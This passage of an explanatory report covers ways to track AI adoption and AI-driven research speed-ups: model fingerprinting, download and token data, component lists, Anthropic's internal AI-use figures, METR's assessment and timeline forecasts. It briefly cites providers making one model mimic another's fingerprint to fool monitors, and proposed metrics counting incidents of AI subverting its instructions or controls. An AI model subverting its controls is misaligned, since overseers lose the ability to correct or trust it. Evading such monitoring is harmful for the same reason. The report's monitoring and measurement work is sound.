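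*FLIPS* (2026) is about telling apart variants of the same model. Its method uses pseudo-random sequences and needs considerably fewer queries than an earlier method for catching providers that substitute one model for another. This could help date an unannounced change. A monitor who sends the same queries to a bank's chat assistant every Monday might notice that the signature changed between two Mondays, even if they couldn't name either model. The cause could be a new model or only new settings, but the monitor would know which week to ask the bank about.

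### A perfect test that failed on new cases

One of the simplest fingerprints of a model is the number of tokens it divides a text into. Many APIs report this number for each prompt because they charge by the token, and models from different developers often divide text differently. If a sentence takes 23 tokens on one model and 26 on another, a monitor can tell the models apart without examining their answers. This still works if a hidden instruction adds, say, 400 tokens to every prompt, because the monitor can subtract one prompt's count from another's to cancel out the added tokens.

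*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested this idea more strictly than usual. The method worked perfectly on the cases used to develop it. The researchers then froze the threshold and applied the method to a holdout, a set of cases kept aside for the final test. Only half of the holdout cases gave usable measurements, and among those, the method recognised half of the pairs of related models. If usable measurements were as common for related pairs as for others, the method found about a quarter of all related pairs in the holdout.

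Token counts can show that two interfaces divide text in the same way, but they can't show on their own that two models belong to the same family, because developers can reuse each other's method of dividing text without using each other's models. The study also recommends repeating measurements over time and recording a failed measurement separately from a mismatch. If a product doesn't report token counts, that isn't evidence that it runs on a different model.

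The same caution applies to any fingerprinting method with near-perfect accuracy on the models its developers chose. Before relying on it, a monitor should try it on a few products whose base model is known but was not used to develop the method. Composer 2.5 is convenient because Cursor has named its base model. A provider can also make one model imitate another's fingerprint, as *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* warns.

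Fingerprinting also requires a product that responds to outsiders. Any Airbnb guest can send questions to the support assistant, but guests never see the output of the model that summarises support cases. That model handles about three times as many cases as the assistant does conversations, so outsiders can't test the larger of Airbnb's two known uses. They can't test the insurer's summaries either, though a claims handler could.

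### What software dependencies reveal

Most programs rely on packages, components that other people wrote, and developers list them in a file so that a computer can install them automatically. These lists are public for open-source software. Specialists can also sometimes find traces of packages inside an application installed on a phone or computer. If a new version of a program includes an AI company's package, the program's developers have probably at least experimented with calling that company's models, and the version's release date shows when.

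However, a package can be misleading about which model a program uses. Many hosting services accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so a program can use OpenAI's package to send requests to a Qwen model on the company's own server. The address the program sends requests to is better evidence than the package's name, but companies often keep it in a private settings file. Developers also leave packages in a program's package list after abandoning the experiment that needed them.

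Package download counts can also mislead because automated systems do most of the downloading. A team that reinstalls a package before each of 200 daily tests can generate 200 downloads a day. Another firm may download the package once, keep an internal copy and distribute it to a thousand engineers. Download counts would make the team look far more important than the firm. A sudden rise in downloads may therefore come from a few large teams changing how they test their software.

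### Why a download is not a deployment

Model downloads are among the few public measures of open-weight AI, because provider logs don't cover models that firms host themselves. According to the House committees' report, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, Chinese models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads from the leading repository for open models. This is good evidence that developers are interested in Chinese models, but it isn't an estimate of American business use, because the repository serves users around the world, including students and researchers who may try a model only briefly.

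A company can download a model without relying on it. DoorDash, for example, distinguished the models its engineers had downloaded or evaluated from the 25 model families it had authorised and deployed in a "non-trivial" way. Even the second category has a low threshold of $5,000 in computing costs per family, so all 25 may have cost as little as $125,000 in total, which wouldn't pay for one experienced engineer. Some may cost far more, but the count alone doesn't show which are large systems and which are modest trials.

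Downloads can also understate use. Airbnb's summarising model handles 250,000 support cases and calls a day, or about 91 million a year. The company or its service provider needs to download the original weights only once, which adds as much to the download count as one student downloading the same model.

Token records come closer to measuring use. The three models with the most token use on OpenRouter, a routing service, in October 2026 were Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, another Reuters story, published in The Jerusalem Post. But OpenRouter's customers aren't typical businesses, and Ramp estimated from payments to such services that only 3.6 percent of its own customers used open-weight models in August. That figure doesn't contradict the 41 percent of downloads, because it covers businesses that pay a particular kind of intermediary,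 while the download figure covers models that developers fetch from a repository. Neither figure includes Airbnb's arrangement unless its service provider is one of those intermediaries.

Download counts are still worth following for early warning, because someone has to obtain the weights before a self-hosted system can work. A monitor could record downloads in the weeks after each release and compare them with those of earlier models of similar size. If a model too large for a personal computer is downloaded unusually often, businesses are more likely than hobbyists to be responsible. The monitor could then look for the model's name in job advertisements and on the price lists of hosting companies, which have little reason to offer a model without customer demand.

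Licences may also make some of this use easier to trace. The committees found that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement with the developer. A company that complies will have a contract and perhaps a payment on record, neither of which existed in Airbnb's or DoorDash's case. Smaller users would remain as hard to find.

### Component lists from vendors

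The committees grouped some of their report's twelve recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". Of the twelve, a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials deal most directly with identification. A bill of materials lists the models in a product, so the customer no longer has to infer them from the product's traffic or answers.

The list has to include a model's ancestors to be of much use. Townsend (2026), in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reports Cisco research that found a country-of-origin label can hide the earlier models a model depends on. For example, a list that gave only the finished model and its developer would have read "Composer 2, Anysphere, United States", which is accurate but omits its base, Kimi K2.5. The standard would also have to specify when an ancestor no longer needs to be listed. By Cursor's figures, the base's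 share of the compute fell from about a quarter in Composer 2 to at most 15 percent in Composer 2.5, and someone will eventually argue that 2 percent is too small to list.

Component lists depend on vendors to fill them in accurately, and vendors often treated the FactSheets for state and local governments as marketing. Even if fingerprinting is too unreliable to identify an unknown model, it could help check whether a product behaves like the model named on its list. This check requires one comparison instead of 50, so a false match is much less likely, and a clear mismatch would give the customer a reason to question the vendor.

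The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow procedure for waivers. Under a ban, contractors would have to find out which models their suppliers use, and each waiver would create a dated record of a model and its purpose. But suppliers that risk losing a contract would also have a stronger motive to leave the model off the list.

If the insurers' contracts had required the vendor to send a new component list whenever it added or replaced a model, all two hundred insurers would have received a dated notice of the March update, naming the AI company behind the summaries. A regulator that collected the notices could have counted them the same week. None of the technical methods can provide this information for embedded features.

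## AI use inside the companies that build it

A component list includes only models that have been put into products, so it can't cover a model that its developer still uses only in-house. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that it used its most capable models extensively for research and engineering, and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its production systems.

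### Why developers use new models first

An AI developer's engineers can connect a new model to their own tools as soon as it works, while a public release also requires safety tests, documentation and enough servers for paying customers. The developer also has more to gain from using the model than most customers do, because its main business is writing software and running experiments. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. It says this could eventually lead to *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help, but that it hasn't reached this point.

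Forecasters who follow only released models will lag behind what companies have internally, and the gap will widen as research speeds up. If a company uses each model internally for three months before releasing it, outsiders are three months of progress behind. If the company then starts improving its models twice as fast, the same three-month delay leaves outsiders behind by what used to be six months of progress.

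Unreleased models can also change the measured trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a chart of the abilities of Anthropic's models over time. Including internal models in the chart raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. One can then no longer argue, as one could from the public models alone, that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

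### Snapshots instead of start dates

The most useful date for a forecaster would be the day a company's staff began using each model, because the time between that day and the public announcement is the lead that insiders have. Published data are seldom enough to calculate this lead. Anthropic's recent disclosures instead describe the situation on a particular day or in a particular month, so readers can calculate only how old the information was when it was published.

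| Disclosure | What it describes | Public by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report | Models as of 15 July 2026 | 14 August | 30 days |
| Share of research led by Claude | August 2026 | 17 September | 17 days after the month ended |
| Share of code written by Claude | September 2026 | 27 October | 27 days after the month ended |

These delays are about as short as those of the Census Bureau's survey. But a model in the July snapshot might have been in use since June or since March, and the length of the insiders' lead would differ.

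### Nine-tenths of the code

In the documents for its planned initial public offering, Anthropic stated that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported the figure more loosely, as about 90 percent of Claude's code. The amended filing also states that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

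The two figures don't fit together well. Suppose an engineer wrote one unit of code a day in 2024, all by hand, and now contributes 45. If Claude wrote 90 percent of that, the engineer would still be writing 4.5 units by hand, more than four times as much as before, which is hard to believe. If the engineer still wrote one unit by hand, Claude's share would be 44/45, or about 98 percent. So either the true share is well above 90 percent, or the two figures count different things, such as contributions and lines.

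Neither figure measures how fast research is going. If coding takes up a share *c* of a project's time, and AI makes it *k* times faster while everything else takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*k*).

With *c* at one half and *k* at 45, the result is 1.96. Even infinitely fast coding couldn't raise it above 2. If coding took up only 30 percent of the time, the project would be 1.4 times as fast. The formula somewhat underestimates the speedup, because researchers who can get code with almost no effort will choose projects that involve more of it. But it shows why a 45-fold increase in code is compatible with a modest increase in speed.

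Some of the extra code may also be worth little. In 2025, when 90 percent was still a prediction, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a guess that such a share would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to produce "lots of very low value code". Anthropic has reported an eightfold increase in code but, according to the news site tokenfeed, called this almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain. A survey of 130 employees put the gain at about four times, which Anthropic also thought was somewhat too high.

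If the eightfold and 45-fold figures have the same baseline, the amount of code per engineer grew more than fivefold within months. No estimate of the overall pace of Anthropic's research has risen nearly as much, so code volume is a poor measure of research speed. It is better evidence of how heavily the company uses AI, since occasional use couldn't produce such numbers.

### A quarter of the research

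Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the amount of AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. By the first measure, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Campbell (2026) reported the figure on 17 September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

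The method sorts research tasks by how far AI has automated them, using ratings from Anthropic's own models. "Led" is one of the higher levels and still involves human supervision. This measure is closer to what forecasters want than the share of code written by AI, since research also includes choosing experiments and interpreting results.

Using a model as the judge introduces some error. A change of classifier caused a four-point difference in Anthropic's customer data, but an error of that size can't explain a rise of 25 points. The boundary between levels could matter more. If many tasks were just short of "led by Claude" in the spring, a small improvement in the model could have moved them all into that level by August.

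AI's share of tasks can also rise without AI replacing anyone. Suppose a team completes 100 tasks a month, all led by people. It then has Claude run 35 small experiments a month that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. Claude now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26 percent, while people still lead 100. Research may be going faster, but how much faster depends on how useful those 35 experiments are.

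Forecasters have extrapolated the figure anyway. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who expects from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line from 1 percent in February through 26 percent in August reaches 90 percent in late 2027. Many technologies spread along an S-curve, and one drawn through the same two points reaches 90 percent around the beginning of February 2027. The straight line gives 43 percent for December 2026 and the S-curve gives 79 percent, so one more reading from Anthropic would do much to show which is more accurate.

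### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outside researchers have also looked for the effect of this AI use on the speed of progress. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California that tests advanced AI models, sent staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

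METR concluded in a result published on 5 November that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 this score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

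Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first explanation is correct, some of the apparent acceleration is not real. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply well to messier work.

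A company can also improve its models faster by buying more chips. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. That guess is much less certain than the estimate of the pace, and METR thinks other factors probably had an influence in late 2025.

### A forecast that moved

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its prediction of when AI will take over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a *superhuman AI researcher* as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it an even chance before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027.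 They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

They name METR's report as the biggest single reason. First they worked out how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and arrived at a factor of 1.7. One can get there by treating the 80 percent as a share of the growth factor's logarithm:

2^0.8 = 1.74.

Their August model had given a less than 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November, even with the settings most favourable to fast progress. They then estimated the arrival date in several ways.

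| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste" (judgement about research) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
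| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share much of their data. The first depends on METR's estimate, which is based on Anthropic's data, and the fourth uses the automation levels behind the 26 percent figure. The fifth uses self-reports, which Lifland and colleagues say may be too optimistic. If Anthropic is unusual among AI companies, or its benchmark scores are misleading, several of the dates would have to change.

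The factor of 1.7 is also sensitive to its inputs. If METR's estimate of the pace were 1.3 instead of 2, the same calculation would give 1.2. If AI caused half of the acceleration instead of 80 percent, it would give 1.4. Lifland and colleagues were right to shorten their forecast after observing something they had thought so unlikely, but such uncertain evidence supports the direction of the change better than its size.

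Internal evidence had already influenced their previous forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) began using "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. They estimated how long *uplift* − 1 takes to double and extended that trend. A rise from 1.5 to 2 counts as one doubling, because the extra speed goes from 0.5 to 1. They preferred this to their older method, based on the length of coding tasks models could complete, because it was unclear what length would amount to full automation. The update shortened their forecast only slightly. In November, they changed it because of a new measurement from inside one company.

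Others had expected less acceleration or were less surprised by it. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He also notes that Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times in the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. A forecaster who read such documents closely would have had to revise their forecast less.

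The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. That assumption was in some doubt by early December, because Anthropic had delayed training its next model and introduced a two-week wait for AI self-improvement, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news. If the delay lasts, the forecast could get the date wrong even if its model of AI research is right.

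### What companies have to report

The code figures appeared in Anthropic's prospectus, a document that American securities law requires a company to file before it sells shares to the public. A prospectus is a more formal source than a blog post, since investors may sue over false statements in it. But the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". A prospectus is meant to inform investors about a business, and a company that isn't selling shares doesn't have to produce one.

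*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that a reporting system designed for this purpose could collect, and recommends that governments create ways to report some of them confidentially. The metrics include how a company divides its computing power, how often it uses AI in high-stakes decisions, the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than people, and incidents in which AI subverts its instructions or controls. The paper also suggests that companies track how researchers spend their time, which would supply the value of *c* in the coding formula above.

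No metric is reliable alone, in their view, but several together can compensate for each other's weaknesses. If Claude's share of research tasks rises while researchers spend as many hours as before on the same work, the tasks Claude leads are probably extra ones. If the hours fall instead, Claude is more likely to be replacing human work. Anthropic's published share isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

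Chan and colleagues suggest publishing industry-wide totals to protect commercial secrets. This would offer little protection because there are only a few leading AI companies. If two companies reported and a government published their sum, each could subtract its own number and learn the other's. Publishing rounded figures or ranges would help, but it would hide small changes. Chan and colleagues think that public sources are good enough to start estimating headcount and the use of computing power, so outsiders can do some of this work without any new law.

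Americans for Responsible Innovation's October proposal for mandatory disclosure would go further. Mowshowitz supports a quicker option, first suggested by the journalist Kelsey Piper, in which Congress would subpoena Anthropic and read the unredacted evidence. A subpoena could produce much better information than a blog post, but only about the moment when the company answers it, and forecasters also need later updates.

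### Choosing what to publish

AI companies have started to publish more information voluntarily. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's *pretraining loss* for models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it does so. Anthropic responded with its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that AI companies rarely share such data.

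Loss could give unusually early warning, because a company can measure it before anyone uses the model. It can also help forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which among other things teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how well they do research. Loss also doesn't measure whether a company's staff use the model.

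The August risk report illustrates a more general weakness of disclosures chosen by a company. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

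The public statement was true if the central estimate was right, but it gave readers a worse idea of the situation than "about 2" would have. The difference matters because Anthropic has set a threshold for early warning about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, concluding from the assessment that research had already passed Anthropic's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic considered itself close to the threshold, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

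Outside review was useful even before METR got this much access. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People also find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. A careful reader could have made this criticism without special access, but couldn't have supplied the missing data.

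### What inspectors may publish

METR's stay at Anthropic produced better evidence, but most of it remained private. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

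The concern about confidentiality is reasonable, since a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace could help a competitor do the same. But confidentiality also means outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR reduced this problem with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. If METR couldn't mention redactions, readers couldn't tell whether a thin public argument was due to weak evidence or confidential evidence.

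Lorica notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. It was there by invitation and relied largely on data that Anthropic provided. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that the public has learned about AI and its risks mainly from the companies themselves. METR's involvement improves on that arrangement because METR is independent of Anthropic, but a company with something worse to hide might not invite anyone.

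METR's assessment deserves more weight than the 90 percent or 26 percent figures in judging whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, because METR examined unreleased models' scores, questioned staff and publicly disagreed with the company. But a single inspection is less useful for following a trend than a number published every month with the same definition. Anthropic has said it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as Claude's share of research.

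Such evaluators could combine the two advantages by rating a sample of research tasks themselves each month and publishing how often they agreed with Claude's ratings. They could also publish the date staff first used each new model. These dates would be of little use to competitors, but they would let forecasters calculate how long before release a company starts using its models.

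## Combining sources into an early warning

Until AI companies publish such dates, forecasters have to work with sources that are late, incomplete or both. Combining several sources can help, because an integration missing from one may appear in another. But two sources can share a mistake, and a fast source can gradually become a poor proxy without anyone noticing.

### The sources compared

Each lag in the table is the time between a trace's creation and its publication, based on actual release dates. Two of the traces, tenders and job advertisements, can appear before the integration.

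For job advertisements, the lag depends on who does the analysis. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) uses nearly 194 million American advertisements, each with the day it first appeared, but the data end in July 2026 and the paper came out in November. The job site Indeed updates its index of advertisements every week, according to *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025), though that index tracks hiring in general rather than AI jobs.

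| Source | Routes covered | Lag | Can outsiders run it? | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Any, if the respondent knows about it | 18 days | No, but results are public | Respondents overlook uses |
| Ramp's payment index | Paid APIs and AI subscriptions | About 11 days after the month ends | No, but results are public | Unusually keen customers; no bundled AI |
| Provider usage records | APIs and business accounts | Six weeks to five months | No | A vendor with many clients counts once |
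| Procurement notices | Government purchases that mention AI | None once posted | Yes | False positives; delivery unknown |
| Federal AI inventory | Any, including embedded features, at civilian agencies | Weeks to more than a year | No, but results are public | Changes in reporting |
| Job advertisements | Internal tools and API connections | A week to over a year | Yes, with purchased data | Many adopters hire nobody |
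| AI traces in text | Staff who draft with AI | None once posted | Yes | Drafting mistaken for integration |
| Signed code commits | Coding agents | About a day | Yes | Depends on one product's settings |
| Model fingerprinting | APIs and open-weight models behind a public interface | Days, once someone tests | Yes | False matches |
| AI companies' disclosures | Use before release | 17 to 30 days | No | The company chooses what to publish |

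The fastest sources outsiders can use are procurement notices, text and commits. But procurement notices cover only government purchases, and text and commits mostly show employees using AI tools. Only the federal inventory includes a direct question about embedded features, and it is among the slowest sources. Someone who chose sources by speed alone would miss most embedded features.

### Correcting for lag

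If use doubles every *d* months and a source is *L* months late, true use is 2^(*L*/*d*) times the reading. With a doubling time of six months and a source nine months late, that is

2^(9/6) = 2^1.5 = 2.8.

So a perfectly accurate source can still be wrong by nearly a factor of three on the day it comes out.

A publication lag matters more when the quantity being measured grows quickly. Output tokens in ChatGPT Enterprise rose sevenfold in the nine months to March 2026, doubling about every 3.2 months. Chatterji and colleagues published that figure in August. If growth had continued at the same pace, use was by then about three times as high as in their latest data. The share of firms using AI in BTOS grew at a rate that would take about 20 months to double, so the survey's 18-day lag makes a difference of only half a percentage point.

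The formula works for quantities that can keep doubling, such as tokens, but not for shares, since 60 percent of firms can't become 120 percent. For a share, applying the growth to the odds is safer, meaning the share of adopters divided by the share of non-adopters. If a source nine months late shows that 30 percent of firms have adopted, the odds are 0.43. Multiplying the odds by 2.8 gives 1.21, or 55 percent of firms. Multiplying the share itself would have given 85 percent.

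Both corrections assume that growth continued at its old rate, so a corrected figure can't show that the rate has changed. A monitor should publish the raw reading next to it.

### How much a signal is worth

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 100 have built AI into their customer service. A monitor looks for a signal of this, such as a job advertisement for an engineer to connect a language model. The signal appears for 40 percent of the adopters and 5 percent of the other firms, which is 40 adopters and 45 non-adopters. A firm with the signal therefore has a probability of 40/85, or 47 percent, of being an adopter, up from 10 percent before the signal was observed.

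Now add a second signal of the same quality, perhaps a payment to an AI company. If it is independent of the first, it appears for 16 of the 40 adopters and for about 2.25 of the 45 other firms. The probability rises to 16/18.25, or 88 percent. The same calculation is quicker with odds. Each signal is eight times as common among adopters (0.40/0.05), so each multiplies the odds by eight:

1/9 × 8 × 8 = 64/9, or 88 percent.

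A second signal that only repeats the first adds no evidence. If the monitor finds the same advertisement on another job board, all 85 firms have both signals and the probability stays at 47 percent. Similarly, even dozens of news stories about one programmer's discovery that Composer 2 ran on Kimi would count as one signal. Moonshot's own statement was a second signal.

Most real pairs of signals fall somewhere in between. A company that wants to look modern may mention AI in both its advertisements and its annual report, whether or not it uses it. If the second signal appears for 70 percent of the flagged adopters and 50 percent of the flagged non-adopters, it raises the probability of adoption from 47 percent to only 55 percent.

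The absence of a signal is weak evidence that a firm has not adopted. In the example, 60 adopters and 855 other firms have no advertisement, so a firm without one has a 6.6 percent chance of being an adopter, down from 10 percent. The starting probability also matters a great deal. If only 1 percent of firms had adopted, a firm with an advertisement would have a 7.5 percent chance of being an adopter.

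The 40 and 5 percent figures are invented. Nobody seems to have measured the real rates for job advertisements or payments. Measuring them would require a group of firms whose AI use is already known from an audit.

### Adopters on neither list

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch are marked. Given two lists of AI adopters, the same method can estimate how many adopters are missing from both.

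Say that advertisements identify 200 firms and payments identify 300, with 60 firms on both lists. Payment records therefore include 60 of the 200 firms found through advertisements, or 30 percent. If they include 30 percent of all adopters as well, the total is

200 × 300 / 60 = 1,000.

The two lists together contain 200 + 300 − 60 = 440 firms, which leaves 560 unseen.

The estimate is weak because it assumes that payment records cover all adopters as well as they cover the firms that advertise. Large firms are more likely to be on both lists. Indeed Hiring Lab found that in late 2025 about one company in twenty had a job advertisement mentioning AI, and that 1 percent of companies had posted almost 90 percent of these advertisements. Those companies presumably buy more AI too. The lists therefore overlap too much, which makes the estimated total too small.

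Splitting the firms by size shows how large the error can be. The same 200, 300 and 60 could consist of these two groups:

| Firms | In advertisements | In payments | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50 | 80 | 40 | 100 |
| Small | 150 | 220 | 20 | 1,650 |
| Sum | 200 | 300 | 60 | 1,750 |

There would then be 1,310 unseen adopters instead of 560, nearly all of them small firms. A monitor who knows each firm's size can correct for it, but other shared causes, such as a manager's enthusiasm for AI, are harder to observe.

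Dependence can also work in the opposite direction. A firm that buys a finished product may not need an engineer, and a firm that runs a downloaded model may have no AI company to pay. If most firms only bought or only built, few would be on both lists and the estimated total would be too high. A study of European firms by Hoffreumon and colleagues (2024), which Castellacci reviews, provides some evidence against this. It found that buying and building AI tend to go together, but its data are from early 2020, before a firm could buy a chatbot subscription for a few dollars.

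Errors in matching and classifying firms also distort the estimate. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* had to link employers to their parent companies through names and records of subsidiaries. If a monitor fails to match 30 of the 90 firms that are on both lists, the estimate is 1,000 instead of 667. If 40 of the 200 firms found through advertisements don't use AI, the estimate should be 800 instead of 1,000.

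None of these corrections would help count the two hundred insurers whose claims software began to write summaries. They hired nobody and paid no AI company, so they could not appear on either list. The estimate covers only adopters that could have been found, so it would be the same whether or not these insurers existed. A third list would help only if such firms could appear on it. Castellacci also reviews a 2022 study of British firms that combined intellectual property records, website text and job advertisements. The adopters it identified were larger and more productive than other firms, perhaps partly because larger, more productive firms leave more of these traces.

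The best remedy is to survey a random sample of the firms on neither list. Suppose an industry has 10,000 firms and the lists together contain 440, leaving 9,560. If interviewers visit 200 of those and find AI at 30, or 15 percent, that implies about 1,430 unseen adopters, with a 95 percent range of roughly 960 to 1,900. The range is wide, but the estimate includes firms like the insurers, provided the interviewers look at the software and don't just ask the finance department.

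### How Google Flu Trends failed

Google Flu Trends, which began in November 2008, was an early warning system that used people's searches as a proxy for flu. It estimated the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took one to two weeks to come out, while Google's estimate was ready about a day after each week ended. Google built the system by comparing the 50 million most common searches with official flu figures from 2003 to 2007 and keeping the 45 that matched best.

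*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared ten flu seasons of Google's estimates with the official data. The estimates explained 91 percent of the weekly variation in the national figures in the years Google used to fit the model, but only 64 percent in live use. For New York State, the share fell from 89 percent to 3 percent.

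The system then missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. At the peak of that wave, 2.7 percent of visits nationwide were for flu-like illness, while Google's estimate peaked at 1.5 percent. Over the whole wave, it registered only about 3 percent of the excess illness that doctors reported.

Google rebuilt the model that autumn using data from the pandemic, and replaced its past estimates with the new model's. The new estimates show 94 percent of the excess illness in the spring wave, so anyone who looked at the revised history would have thought the system had worked.

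In the winter of 2012–13 the new model failed in the opposite direction, estimating a peak of 10.6 percent of visits when the actual peak was 6.1 percent. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* adds that the estimated peak came three weeks late. The model had also crossed its epidemic threshold eight weeks before the official data did. Its estimates still explained 90 percent of the weekly variation that season because, although far too high, they rose and fell at about the right times.

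Olson and colleagues suggest two causes. People's search habits may have changed, and the later epidemics differed in season, place and age of patients from those Google had used to fit the model. The choice of searches made this worse. Among 50 million candidates, some will match flu trends by coincidence, and Google's developers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which rise in winter for reasons unrelated to flu. A model based partly on winter searches like these will miss a pandemic in April. Google was also changing its search engine. From 2011 it suggested more related searches, and from 2012 it offered possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could have increased flu searches even if flu cases had not risen.

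Google ended Flu Trends in 2015. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that its bad reputation is mostly undeserved. Earlier critics had compared it with the final official figures, but health officials at the time had only preliminary figures, which also contained errors. Google's mean squared error was still 2.5 times that of the preliminary figures, even excluding 2012–13. But when Kandula and Shaman adjusted each estimate using the official and Google figures from the preceding weeks, the error fell 44 percent overall and 80 percent in 2012–13. The adjusted estimates were more accurate than the preliminary official figures, and adding them improved forecasts up to four weeks ahead in all but two regions.

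So the proxy was useful as long as someone kept correcting it against a slower and better measure. For AI, that measure could be BTOS. A monitor could compare AI's share of job advertisements with BTOS every twelve weeks and adjust the relationship when it shifts. This would add little to the national adoption rate, since BTOS is only 18 days late. It would help more with figures for a single city or a narrow industry, where BTOS has few respondents. Embedded features have no good benchmark yet, so a proxy for them could drift for years before anyone noticed.

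### What has been back-tested

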